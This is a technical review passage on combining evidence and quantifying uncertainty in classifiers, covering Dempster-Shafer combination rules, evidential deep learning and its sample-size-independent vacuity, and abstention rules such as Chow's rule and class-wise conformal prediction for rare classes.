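In *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (1986), Zadeh and Ralescu proposed a test for whether sources can be combined. They imagine a table with one row per individual and one column per source. Each mass is the share of rows with a particular entry. The sources are combinable only if some such table exists in which the two entries overlap in every row.

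The two doctors fail this test, but so do the sources in the first example. The 60% of rows marked A and the 50% marked B would need to have no rows in common, which is impossible. Yen, in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (1987), replied that the masses can instead be conditional distributions, and then the restriction doesn't apply. This interpretation suits classifiers better, because two sources with different information about one patient will often disagree.

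### Yager's rule and discounting

Yager's rule moves the conflict to the ignorance mass instead of discarding it. For the two doctors, this gives a belief of 0.0001 in a tumour and an ignorance mass of 0.9999. The result is cautious, but *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* notes that it provides little specific information. Dubois and Prade's rule keeps more information by assigning each conflicting product to the union of the two sets, which puts 0.98 on "meningitis or concussion".

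Unlike with Dempster's rule, the result of Yager's rule can depend on the order in which sources are combined. If two sources assign all their mass to A and one assigns all its mass to B, combining them one at a time gives A if the source supporting B comes first, but complete ignorance if it comes last. Combining all the sources at once avoids this.

Shiraishi and colleagues switch to Yager's rule only when the conflict is exactly 1, because Dempster's rule would then divide by zero. This makes the output unstable when the conflict is close to 1. If one of the classifier's rules puts a mass of 1 on A and another puts 1 on B, the output is complete ignorance. If the first rule instead puts 0.999 on A and 0.001 on ignorance, the output is B with certainty.

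Discounting keeps Dempster's rule but first multiplies each source's masses by an estimate of its reliability and adds the remainder to ignorance. If both doctors are 90% reliable, the belief in a tumour drops from 1 to 0.01, and meningitis and concussion get 0.47 each. Ignorance gets only 0.05, even though the doctors disagree. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that discounting does not solve the underlying problem when conflict remains high.

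Discounting also needs good estimates of reliability. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting*, estimate reliability from past mistakes, separately for different clusters of cases. In tests on 16 datasets, removing this step lowered the AUC more than removing any other part of their method. Separate estimates could help a rare class if its cases form their own cluster, since an overall estimate mostly reflects performance on the majority class.

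Neither remedy corrects for repeated sources that agree. Five copies of a source that assigns a mass of 0.6 to A produce no conflict, so Yager's rule also gives a belief of 0.99. Discounting each copy by half still gives 0.83.

### Combining fewer sources

The remedies lead to different decisions in the example with five majority rules and one minority rule. The last column uses interval dominance.

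| Method | Majority | Minority | Ignorance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule, all six rules | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.13 | Majority |
| Yager's rule, all six at once | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.57 | Abstain |
| Dempster's rule, all six discounted by half | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.37 | Abstain |
| Dempster's rule, majority rules counted once | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.34 | Minority |

If the five majority rules were independent, the top row would be right. Abstaining is a sensible compromise when nobody knows whether they are, but removing the cause of the error requires counting the shared evidence only once.

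Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tested this approach on their largest trees. The internal nodes above each leaf also cover that leaf's training cases, so combining all the nodes counts those cases repeatedly. They compared combining all the nodes with combining only the leaves. They also tried Denœux's cautious rule, which is designed for overlapping sources and uses only the strongest support for each class. Under this rule, five copies of a source with 0.6 on A would leave the belief in A at 0.6. The table gives averages over 30 datasets.

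| Measure | All nodes, Dempster | Leaves, Dempster | Leaves, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance mass | 0.07% | 22.93% | 37.19% |
| Cases given a single class | 99.9% | 74.3% | 24.0% |
| Output sets that contain the true class | 80.7% | 92.3% | 96.8% |
| Accuracy of the most probable class | 80.6% | 83.2% | 69.6% |
| ECE | 14.9% | 15.8% | 22.1% |

Combining all the nodes almost eliminated ignorance, even though nearly a fifth of the predictions were wrong. Combining only the leaves restored a useful ignorance mass and improved accuracy, but calibration, measured by ECE, became slightly worse despite the larger ignorance mass. The cautious rule was too conservative here, probably because it also discards support that really is separate.

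Even the leaves are not independent, because their degrees of match always sum to 1 for a case within the training range. A case that fully matches one leaf gets an ignorance mass of 0, however few training cases that leaf contains, while a case split evenly between two leaves that both favour A gets 0.25. The ignorance mass therefore partly measures how close a case is to a split in the tree, and a minority case far from any split can receive a confident answer even if its leaf contains few training cases.

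## Evidential neural networks and proofs about what they learn

Evidential deep learning (EDL) trains one neural network to output class probabilities and an ignorance mass, called vacuity. For most common training objectives, the optimal vacuity doesn't depend on the number of examples. Vacuity may therefore be less suited to rare classes, where a network has seen few examples and should have little evidence.

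### From evidence to vacuity

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced the softmax at the end of a classifier with a function whose output is never negative. They suggest ReLU, which turns negative logits into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The K outputs, e₁ to e_K, are the amounts of evidence for the K classes.

1. Add one to each amount of evidence, αₖ = eₖ + 1.
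2. Add up the results to get a total, S.
3. The probability of class k is αₖ/S.
4. The vacuity is K/S.

With two classes and evidence (8, 0), the α values are 9 and 1, which sum to 10. The probability of class A is 0.9, and the vacuity is 2/10, or 0.2.

These numbers also form a mass function of the simple kind described earlier. Each class gets a mass of eₖ/S and ignorance gets the vacuity, so here A has 0.8, B has 0 and ignorance has 0.2. Standard EDL shares the ignorance equally between the classes, which gives A its probability of 0.9. The network's probabilities are therefore pignistic probabilities, and they ignore the class ratio in the same way. Subjective logic, the theory that EDL borrows from, can instead share the ignorance according to each class's base rate (*A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications*, 2024).

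The α values are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is. With two classes, it is a curve over the probability of A, and the curve is flat for α = (1, 1). For α = (9, 1), its mean is 0.9, and 95% of its area lies between 0.66 and 0.997. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) proves that mass functions of this kind and Dirichlet distributions correspond one to one.

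| Evidence for A and B | α | Probability of A | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 8, 0 | 9, 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 80, 8 | 81, 9 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 4, 4 | 5, 5 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

A softmax network would give the same output in the second and third rows, while EDL separates them. But vacuity depends only on the total amount of evidence, so eight units that all support one class give the same vacuity as eight split evenly between classes.

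An EDL network learns how much evidence to output from the training loss, not by counting patients, so the loss determines whether the evidence behaves like a count. By counting, a statistician who started with the flat curve and then saw eight similar patients, all in class A, would get α = (9, 1).

An EDL network produces a single mass function in one pass. It doesn't combine separate sources, as Dempster's rule does, so it requires no assumption that sources are independent, and there is no conflict to discard. Some systems use both EDL and Dempster's rule. For example, *Trusted Multi-View Classification with Dynamic Evidential Fusion* (2022) obtains one Dirichlet distribution from each view of a case and then fuses them.

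### The loss

Let yₖ be 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, and let p̂ₖ be the network's probability for class k. The loss that Sensoy and colleagues chose for one case is

loss = Σₖ (yₖ − p̂ₖ)² + Σₖ p̂ₖ(1 − p̂ₖ)/(S + 1) + λ · KL.

The first sum is the squared error of the probabilities. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, which shrinks as the total evidence grows. The last term pulls evidence for the other classes towards zero. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, to compare the network's Dirichlet distribution with the flat one, after removing any evidence for the labelled class. The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data, so that the network doesn't settle too early on assigning no evidence to any class.

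If the evidence is (8, 0) and the label is A, the squared error is 0.02, the variance is 0.016 and the KL term is zero. If the label is B, the squared error is 1.62, the variance is unchanged and the KL term is 1.31 at full weight.

Sensoy and colleagues also derived a version that replaces the squared error with the expected log loss, but found that it produced excessive evidence and was less stable. Other papers use that version anyway, including *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), which compares uncertainty estimates.

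The original penalty does not apply to evidence for the labelled class, so the loss keeps falling as that evidence grows. If the label is A, raising the evidence from (8, 0) to (80, 0) cuts the loss from 0.036 to 0.0006. Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, attribute excessive evidence on unfamiliar inputs to this. Many later objectives penalize all the evidence, which stops it from growing without limit but introduces another problem.

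### A target that ignores sample size

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) address that problem with a proof in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* They first show that several objectives with different motivations are equivalent. Each minimises the average KL divergence from the network's Dirichlet distribution to a target for the observed label. If the label is A, the target has ν units of evidence for A and none for any other class. The engineer sets ν by choosing the penalty weight λ, since ν = 1/λ.

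When similar cases carry different labels, the network has to compromise between several targets. Let ηₖ(x) be the true share of label k among cases with features x. The distribution with the lowest average divergence is a weighted geometric mean of the targets. For Dirichlet distributions, taking that mean amounts to averaging the parameters, so at the optimum

αₖ(x) = 1 + ν · ηₖ(x).

The shares ηₖ sum to 1, so the total evidence is always ν and

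vacuity = K/(K + ν).

Neither formula contains the number of training cases. With two classes and ν = 8, inputs that always belong to A get evidence of (8, 0), and inputs split evenly between the classes get (4, 4). The vacuity is 0.2 for both. More data brings the network closer to these values but doesn't change them. Lowering λ from 1/8 to 1/100 cuts the vacuity from 0.2 to 0.02, even with the same training data.

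The same formula implies that when vacuity is large enough to notice, the predicted probabilities of rare classes are much too high. If the true probability of the minority class is 0.01, the optimal network with ν = 8 gives it (1 + 0.08)/10, or 0.108, which is almost 11 times too high. Raising ν to 1,000 brings the probability down to 0.011, but the vacuity is then only 0.002 everywhere.

### A class seen 20 times and a class seen 20,000 times

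Suppose one class has 20 training cases, another has 20,000, and the two are easy to tell apart. At the optimum, a typical input from either class gets ν units of evidence for its own class, so typical inputs from the two classes have the same vacuity. This is an inference from the theorem, not an experimental result.

| | Class with 20 cases | Class with 20,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuity if evidence equalled the number of cases | 0.09 | 0.0001 |
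| Vacuity at the optimum with ν = 8 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The theorem assumes a network flexible enough to reach the lowest possible loss at every input, and unlimited data, whereas the rare class has only 20 cases. Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, prove a matching result for finite training sets, using the version with the expected log loss and a penalty on all the evidence. If the network reaches the minimum loss on its training set, each training case gets exactly ν units of evidence for its training label. Every training case then has the same vacuity, including the 20 from the rare class.

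Their derivation also explains why evidence doesn't accumulate across similar cases. They show that training with this loss is a form of approximate Bayesian inference in a model where every case has its own class probabilities. Each case starts from the flat distribution and updates it with a single label, counted ν times. Eight similar patients therefore produce eight separate updates of size ν, whereas counting their labels together would produce one update of size eight.

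A network that memorises a mislabelled case assigns ν units of evidence to the wrong class, and the case has the same vacuity as a correctly labelled one.

Neither result determines the vacuity of a new input that differs from the training cases. A real network may fit the rare class less well and output less evidence for it, so vacuity could be higher for that class. But that difference would come from incomplete learning, and longer training or a larger network might remove it.

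### Which objectives the proof covers

The exact formula applies to three groups of methods.

- Reverse-KL prior networks, which also train on examples of unfamiliar data.
- Belief Matching, which combines the expected log loss with a penalty on all the evidence.
- Posterior Networks and their successor NatPN, which calculate evidence from an estimate of how common similar inputs are, but train that estimate with an equivalent loss.

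With squared error and a penalty on all the evidence, the target is also fixed, but it isn't a Dirichlet distribution and has no simple formula. The result for the optimum doesn't cover a variant based on Fisher information, methods that imitate a group of networks, or the earlier forward-KL prior networks, which measure the divergence in the opposite direction.

Shen and colleagues' theorem covers a slightly different loss from the original one by Sensoy and colleagues, because they write its penalty as if it applied to all the evidence. The best output is still independent of sample size under the original loss. If an objective averages the same loss over all cases and the network can fit any function, the best output for an input depends only on the label frequencies at that input. For inputs that always belong to one class, the original loss approaches its minimum as evidence grows without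 limit, so vacuity tends to zero whether the class has 20 cases or 20,000.

### Related critiques and experiments

Viktor Bengs, Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman began this line of criticism in 2022. They proposed that epistemic uncertainty should fall as the data grow and vanish in the limit, and argued that losses of this kind cannot achieve both. According to Shen and colleagues, two of the three proofs by Bengs and colleagues wrongly treat the entropy of a distribution concentrated on a single point as zero instead of minus infinity. Correcting this error invalidates the theorem about weak penalties. The theorem about strong penalties still holds, and in a stronger form, because the fixed target leaves some uncertainty in the limit for any positive penalty weight.

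In a second paper, from 2023, Bengs and colleagues argue that essentially no loss based on observed labels can reward a network for outputting the correct distribution over probabilities. Shen and colleagues reply that this argument applies only to losses of a particular form. A method that first constructs a sensible target distribution and then trains a network to match it can avoid the problem.

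In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) compare EDL with a reference that might be a sensible target. The reference is the spread of predictions an ordinary network would give for an input if it were trained separately on many new training sets of the same size. This spread shows how much the prediction depends on which training data happened to be drawn.

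Without a penalty, EDL fails in one of two ways. Objectives that average the loss over the Dirichlet distribution can reach their minimum when the model is completely certain. Objectives that use only the mean probability cannot distinguish α = (9, 1) from α = (90, 10), because both give class A a probability of 0.9. Adding a penalty stabilises training, but its weight sets what Jürgens and colleagues call an "uncertainty budget" for the training cases as a whole. They prove that for some penalty weights the result must differ from the reference. A well-chosen weight could still work under that theorem, but the formula of Shen and colleagues makes this unlikely, because the reference narrows with more data and the target doesn't.

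In a simulation with one feature and two classes, Jürgens and colleagues approximated the reference by training on 100 resampled datasets. The EDL distributions differed substantially from the reference with 100, 500 and 1,000 cases. Changing the penalty weight by orders of magnitude had little effect on the distance between them.

Results on real images were similar. When Shen and colleagues trained networks covered by their theorem on increasingly large datasets, accuracy rose while epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. They measured this uncertainty by mutual information, another summary of the Dirichlet distribution's spread. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (Yoon and Kim, 2025) reports a similar test on between 500 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, in which the uncertainty of standard EDL changed inconsistently. A network's uncertainty during training can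 therefore differ from the constant value that the theorem predicts at the optimum.

Vacuity can still be useful for ranking inputs, because training raises the total evidence on familiar inputs and it often stays lower on unfamiliar ones. Shen and colleagues therefore describe EDL as a detector of unfamiliar inputs, closely related to existing detectors that use the sum of the exponentiated logits. Jürgens and colleagues also accept that EDL's uncertainty can have a relative meaning. However, a vacuity of 0.2 does not correspond to a fixed amount of data seen by the network.

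### Redesigns in which uncertainty can fall with more data

Two proposals answer the proof by changing what determines the total evidence. Carlotti and colleagues train an ordinary classifier and, separately, estimate the density f(x), which measures how common inputs like x are. With n training cases, they set

αₖ(x) = 1 + n · f(x) · P(k | x),

where P(k | x) is the classifier's probability for class k. The evidence is now roughly a count of similar training cases. If the classes in the earlier example are equally spread out and don't overlap, inputs from the larger class get about 1,000 times as much evidence as inputs from the smaller one. Carlotti and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet distribution concentrates on the true probabilities as n grows, provided that both estimates converge to the right values. Posterior Networks fail to achieve this because they train the density with a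 loss whose target is fixed.

Estimating the density is difficult. A density is a number of cases per unit of volume, so it depends on the scale of the features. Recording one feature in centimetres instead of metres divides the density by 100, and the evidence with it. The trend with more data is still meaningful, but the vacuity of a given input depends on the chosen scale. Images pose a further problem because they have so many dimensions. For CIFAR-10, Carlotti and colleagues estimated the density from 640 features inside the network, and 20 cases would give little information about the shape of a class in 640 dimensions.

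Their tests on CIFAR-10 show what each part contributes. The AUC here is the chance that an unfamiliar image, from CIFAR-100, gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one. The Brier score sums the squared errors over all ten classes for familiar images.

| Version | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.90 | 0.098 |
| Without the density | 0.50 | 0.083 |
| Without the factor n | 0.90 | 0.765 |

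The density alone accounts for the detection of unfamiliar images, but it slightly worsens the Brier score. The factor n does not change the ranking, but without it the evidence is so small that the probabilities are nearly uniform.

Shen and colleagues proposed the other solution themselves in 2024. They argue that EDL fails because it trains a single network and treats it as certain to be the right one. Their alternative trains several networks on different random subsets of the data, then trains one evidential network to reproduce the distribution of their predictions. In their tests, the evidential network's epistemic uncertainty did fall as the data grew. They expect a proof to be possible but leave it for future work, so their argument is less complete than Carlotti and colleagues'. Training the networks also takes a lot of computation, although only the evidential network is needed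 for predictions.

This approach should help with a rare class. Each subset contains a different handful of the 20 cases, so the networks will probably disagree more about that class than about the common one. But disagreement can't reveal an error that all the networks share, and every network would have the boundary shift towards the minority that Lyu and colleagues derived for linear classifiers.

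### Redesigns that mainly improve scores

Yoon and Kim replace the Dirichlet distribution with a more flexible one that can have several peaks. For a handwritten digit that could be a 7 or a 9, it can place one peak near "certainly 7" and another near "certainly 9", while a Dirichlet distribution with the same mean might have a single peak in between. In their CIFAR-10 test, epistemic uncertainty fell steadily as the training set grew from 500 to 50,000 images.

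That is the right direction, but Yoon and Kim claim only that their method mitigates the problem empirically, and they acknowledge that it still relies on external regularisation. Their loss has no penalty towards a fixed flat distribution, so the formula of Shen and colleagues doesn't apply. The loss does include the variance of the predicted distribution, which is smallest when the network is completely certain. A network that could fit anything would therefore reach zero epistemic uncertainty on every training case, whether its class is rare or common. Yoon and Kim prevent this by limiting the size of the network's outputs. The fall in uncertainty may reflect how quickly the network approaches certainty rather than how much it has learned.

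Tang and colleagues derive their loss from variational inference, a standard way of approximating Bayesian calculations. As a result, it penalises all the evidence, including evidence for the labelled class. They also cap the evidence by basing it on the angle between an input's features and a learned prototype for each class. The scores improve considerably. For example, when a network trained on blood cells had to recognise colon tissue as unfamiliar, the AUC rose from 0.31 with standard EDL to 0.72.

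Tang and colleagues' loss, however, is squared error plus a penalty towards a fixed flat distribution, the same form that Shen and colleagues analyse. The new derivation justifies the loss more clearly but does not make vacuity depend on sample size. Tang and colleagues also prove a bound on the loss for new cases. The bound tightens as the training set grows, but it does not show whether vacuity is correct. They use it to justify adding exactly one to the evidence, because it favours the smallest constant allowed and they had already required the constant to be at least one.

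Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, address a different weakness. When the network outputs zero evidence for every class on a training case, the gradient of the loss is also zero, so the network learns nothing from that case's label. With ReLU, this happens whenever all the logits are negative. One network with this problem reached only about 36% accuracy on CIFAR-100, almost 40 points below an ordinary softmax classifier.

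Their remedy is an extra term that is active only when the logit of the labelled class is negative. It pushes this logit up with a force equal to the vacuity, so the push is strongest when there is no evidence. Pandey and colleagues describe their work as separate from the debate about whether evidential uncertainty is reliable, and the term indeed contains no information about sample size. It could still help a rare class whose cases would otherwise get stuck at zero evidence, but mislabelled cases stuck there would get the same push, towards the wrong class.

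## Rules for abstaining and what they guarantee

An abstention rule decides which cases a classifier answers and which it passes to a person. The simplest rules work well only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate. Conformal prediction doesn't need accurate probabilities, but its usual guarantee holds only on average over all cases. A guarantee for a rare class requires labelled examples of that class that the classifier hasn't trained on.

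### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs c. If the most probable class has a posterior probability of p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. Abstaining is cheaper when c is less than 1 − p, so the best policy is to

abstain when p < 1 − c.

This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow developed in papers from 1957 and 1970. If a specialist's review costs a tenth as much as a mistake, c is 0.1 and the classifier should answer only when p is at least 0.9.

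In practice, an engineer knows the classifier's confidence but not the true posterior. If an overconfident classifier reports 0.95 for cases with a posterior of 0.8, the rule has it answer them at an expected loss of 0.2 each, twice the loss from abstaining. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) calls the rule inappropriate for estimated probabilities. That seems too strict, because an estimation error changes the decision only if it moves a case across the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) similarly notes that when c is 0.2, posteriors of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

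A shift towards one class can make the rule answer a riskier case and decline a safer one. Suppose c is 0.1 and the classifier doubles the odds of the majority class, as in the earlier example. A majority case with a posterior of 0.83 gets a confidence of 0.91, so the rule answers it. A minority case with a posterior of 0.94 gets only 0.89, so the rule declines it. A threshold of 0.95 for majority predictions and 0.82 for minority predictions corrects both decisions, which no single threshold can do. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues proposed such class-specific thresholds after finding that Chow's rule did poorly with inaccurate probabilities.

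### Ranking errors without good probabilities

The coverage of a selective classifier is the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Lowering the confidence threshold raises coverage and usually selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage.

In this example, a classifier sorts 1,000 cases into three levels of confidence. For each row, the last two columns show the result of answering the cases in that row and all the rows above it.

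| Cases | Confidence | Share right | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.999 | 98% | 40% | 2% |
| 400 | 0.98 | 90% | 80% | 6% |
| 200 | 0.92 | 70% | 100% | 10.8% |

The classifier is overconfident in every row, but it ranks the cases well. Replacing its confidences with 0.98, 0.90 and 0.70 would make it perfectly calibrated without changing the curve, which depends only on the order of the cases. However, it would change the decisions made under Chow's rule. With c = 0.15 and the original confidences, the classifier answers every case, for a total loss of 108. With the calibrated confidences, it abstains on the last 200 cases, and the total loss falls to 78.

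An engineer who only wants a selective risk of 6% can skip calibration and pick the threshold directly from labelled held-out cases. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee a good ranking. A classifier that reported 0.892 for all 1,000 cases would be calibrated overall, but its confidence couldn't be used to choose which cases to decline.

### Low selective risk with a high minority error rate

A low selective risk can hide many errors on the minority class. Suppose a classifier has answered 1,000 cases.

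| True class | Answered | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 950 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Minority | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |

Raising the threshold may not help much. With two classes, the 20 misclassified minority examples are among 960 majority predictions, only 2.1% of which are wrong. A calibrated classifier could give all 960 a confidence of 0.98, and answering them would be correct under Chow's rule if all errors are equally bad. Reducing the minority's error rate therefore requires a different objective.

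In *Learning to Reject Meets Long-Tail Learning*, Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024) minimise the balanced error on answered cases plus c times the share of cases declined. The balanced error is the average of the error rates of the groups of classes, with each group weighted equally, and is 20.5% here.

Giving minority errors a fixed extra weight isn't enough, because each abstention changes the number of answered cases in its group. Declining one of the wrong minority answers lowers the minority error rate from 40% to 38.8%, while declining one of the right ones raises it to 40.8%. For the majority, declining a wrong answer lowers the rate by only about 0.1 points. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that the best rule is to abstain when

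maxᵧ (pᵧ/aᵧ) < Σᵧ pᵧ(1/aᵧ − mᵧ) − c.

Here pᵧ is the posterior probability of class y. The weight aᵧ is proportional to the share of all cases that belong to y's group and receive an answer, so classes in rarely answered groups count for more. The adjustment mᵧ accounts for how abstaining changes the group's size. The threshold on the right varies from case to case, unlike the threshold in Chow's rule.

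To apply the rule, they use an ordinary trained network's probabilities in place of the posteriors. They find the weights by repeatedly applying the rule and measuring how many cases from each group it answers, and they choose the adjustments on validation data. They tested the rule on three image collections with many rare classes. Classes with 20 or fewer training images form the "tail" group, and the rest form the "head" group. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve for the balanced error, where lower is better.

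| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | 0.509 | 0.409 | 0.131 |
| Chow's rule, with a balanced training loss | 0.359 | 0.213 | 0.111 |
| Balanced-error rule, with ordinary training | 0.292 | 0.205 | 0.108 |

The new rule clearly beat Chow's rule, but a balanced training loss did nearly as well on two of the datasets. The new rule also changes which class the network predicts, so part of its gain would remain even if it never abstained. Chow's rule still had the lowest ordinary error rate. Because the tail is treated as a single group here, the result for the tail can be good even if one of its classes has many errors.

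### Conformal prediction as a rule for abstaining

Conformal prediction outputs a set of classes that contains the true class at a chosen rate t. Papers on conformal prediction also call this rate "coverage", so "set coverage" is a clearer name. The usual version needs n labelled calibration cases that weren't used to train the classifier.

1. Score each calibration case as 1 minus the classifier's probability for the labelled class.
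2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position (n + 1)t, rounded up.
3. For a new case, include every class whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and t = 0.9, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.3.

The guarantee requires only that the new case be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The score of its true class is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being within the threshold. The probabilities don't need to be calibrated. With two classes, temperature scaling doesn't change the sets, because it keeps all the scores in the same order.

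*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström et al., 2025) uses these sets to decide when a two-class classifier should abstain. The classifier answers only when the set contains exactly one class. It abstains when the set contains both classes, which signals an ambiguous case, or is empty, which signals an unusual one.

A set coverage of 95% doesn't mean that 95% of the answers are right. Sets with both classes are never wrong and empty sets always are, so the error rate among the answers is

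(1 − t − share of empty sets) / (share of single-class sets).

Out of 1,000 cases, about 50 sets miss the true class. Suppose 10 sets are empty, 590 contain one class and 400 contain both. The empty sets account for 10 of the misses, so about 40 of the 590 single-class answers are wrong, or 6.8%. If 800 sets contained both classes and 200 contained one, about 50 of the 200 answers would be wrong, or 25%, under the same guarantee.

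The formula needs no labels for the new cases, because the sets of each size can be counted without them. It can also be applied separately to groups defined by a known feature, such as women and men, if each group has its own calibration threshold. This helps with checking small groups. The formula can't be applied separately to each true class, because nobody knows how many of the empty sets belong to the minority class.

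The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so coverage with a particular set may fall below the target. A standard bound that Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use requires aiming for 95.5% set coverage to be 95% sure of reaching 90% with 500 calibration cases. Interval dominance, the earlier rule based on the ignorance mass, has no comparable guarantee.

### An average guarantee and a guarantee for each class

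The standard method can reach 90% set coverage while missing every case of a class that makes up less than 10% of the population. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov, 2026) reports a result close to this extreme for predicting which drugs had failed clinical trials because of toxicity. The study used four chemical datasets and a coverage target of 90%. The class-wise method in the table calculates a separate threshold for each class, using only that class's calibration cases.

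| Dataset | Minority share | Minority set coverage, standard | Minority set coverage, class-wise | Average set size, standard | Average set size, class-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACE (enzyme inhibition) | 46% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| BBBP (entry into the brain) | 23% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 1.05 | 1.26 |
| Tox21 (stress response) | 16% | 38.9% | 89.4% | 1.12 | 1.49 |
| ClinTox (trial toxicity) | 8% | 4.2% | 94.6% | 0.99 | 1.75 |

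They explain the pattern by noting that the minority's shortfall equals the majority's surplus times the ratio of the class sizes. On BBBP, the majority's set coverage was 98.1%, a surplus of 8.1 points. With a class ratio of 3.26, that gives the minority a shortfall of about 26 points. This identity follows from the definition of an average, so an engineer can't use it to predict how large the surplus will be.

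The same problem affects abstention. On BBBP, the standard method made predictions for 95% of all compounds, and 89.7% of those predictions were correct. It made predictions for 84% of the minority compounds, but only 58.4% of those were correct. With class-wise thresholds, the minority figures were 87% and 88.8%.

Majority compounds appear to get most of the larger sets, although Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov describe the drawback as larger sets for the hard class. The paper's average set size of 1.26 means that at least 26% of compounds got both labels, compared with at most 13% of minority compounds. At least 30% of majority compounds must therefore have got both labels. This makes sense, because a looser threshold for the minority label adds that label to many majority compounds.

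### At least 19 calibration examples

A class-wise threshold is the score in position (n + 1)t among the n calibration cases of that class. For t = 0.95 and n = 18, the position is 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there are only 18 scores. The threshold is then infinite, so the class goes into every set, as *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) describes. With 19 cases the position is exactly 19, and the threshold is the highest score. In general,

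n ≥ t/(1 − t),

which gives 9 cases for 90%, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

Below the minimum, every prediction set includes "minority", so a two-class classifier can never output "majority" alone and has to abstain on almost all the easy cases. If 1% of patients belong to the minority, finding 19 of them takes about 1,900 held-out patients on average, and even then a single unusual patient can set the threshold.

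### Data with many rare classes

With hundreds or thousands of classes, many fall below the minimum. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) reports tests at a 90% target on Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of photographs of 1,081 plant species.

| Method | Average set size | Species with set coverage of 50% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.57 | 421 |
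| Standard, with adjusted scores | 2.57 | 180 |
| Class-wise | 780 | 0 |

A prediction set of 780 species is too long for a botanist to read through. The adjusted score divides each class's probability by its share of the training data, so rare species enter the set more easily. The average coverage guarantee still holds, but 180 species remain poorly covered. That count is rough because 69% of the species have fewer than ten test pictures.

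Ding and colleagues also mix the standard and class-wise thresholds. Giving the class-wise threshold 99% of the weight cut the average prediction set from 780 species to 7.6, but lowered the guaranteed average coverage from 90% to 80%. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) instead penalises the scores of common classes to narrow the coverage gap between common and rare classes, but it also guarantees only average coverage.

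In *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees*, Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber (2026) guarantee a minimum for the unweighted average of the classes' set coverages. They give every class the same total weight when calculating the threshold, and aim slightly above the target coverage to allow for small calibration samples. On a reduced Pl@ntNet with 330 species and a target of 95%, their sets averaged 4.4 species with adjusted scores, compared with 263 for the class-wise method. This is a sensible compromise, but it doesn't guarantee coverage for any particular species. The average could still reach 95% if 16 of the 330 species had a set coverage of zero.

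*Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) uses the network's last layer to predict thresholds for classes with no calibration examples. A class whose weights lie close to those of other classes is easy to confuse with them, so it probably needs a looser threshold. In a test on ImageNet with some classes removed from the calibration data, the method raised the lowest set coverage among those classes by 5.8 points (95% interval 0.6 to 11.0) without increasing the average set size. It applies only about a tenth of each predicted change, because applying the full change did great harm.

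That test is easier than most real ones, because the network had trained on many pictures of the removed classes. The gain was 1.9 points on Pl@ntNet and zero on iNaturalist, where the predictions were less accurate. Octadion and colleagues also found that with fewer than about 35 test examples per class, even thresholds chosen using the test labels showed no measurable improvement. Most rare classes in these datasets have too few test examples to tell yet whether such a method works.

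### Training a network to abstain on noisy labels

A network can also learn when to abstain. Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, add an "abstain" output to an ordinary classifier. Let a be the probability on that output and p the probability of the labelled class. The loss is

(1 − a) · [−log(p/(1 − a))] + λ · [−log(1 − a)].

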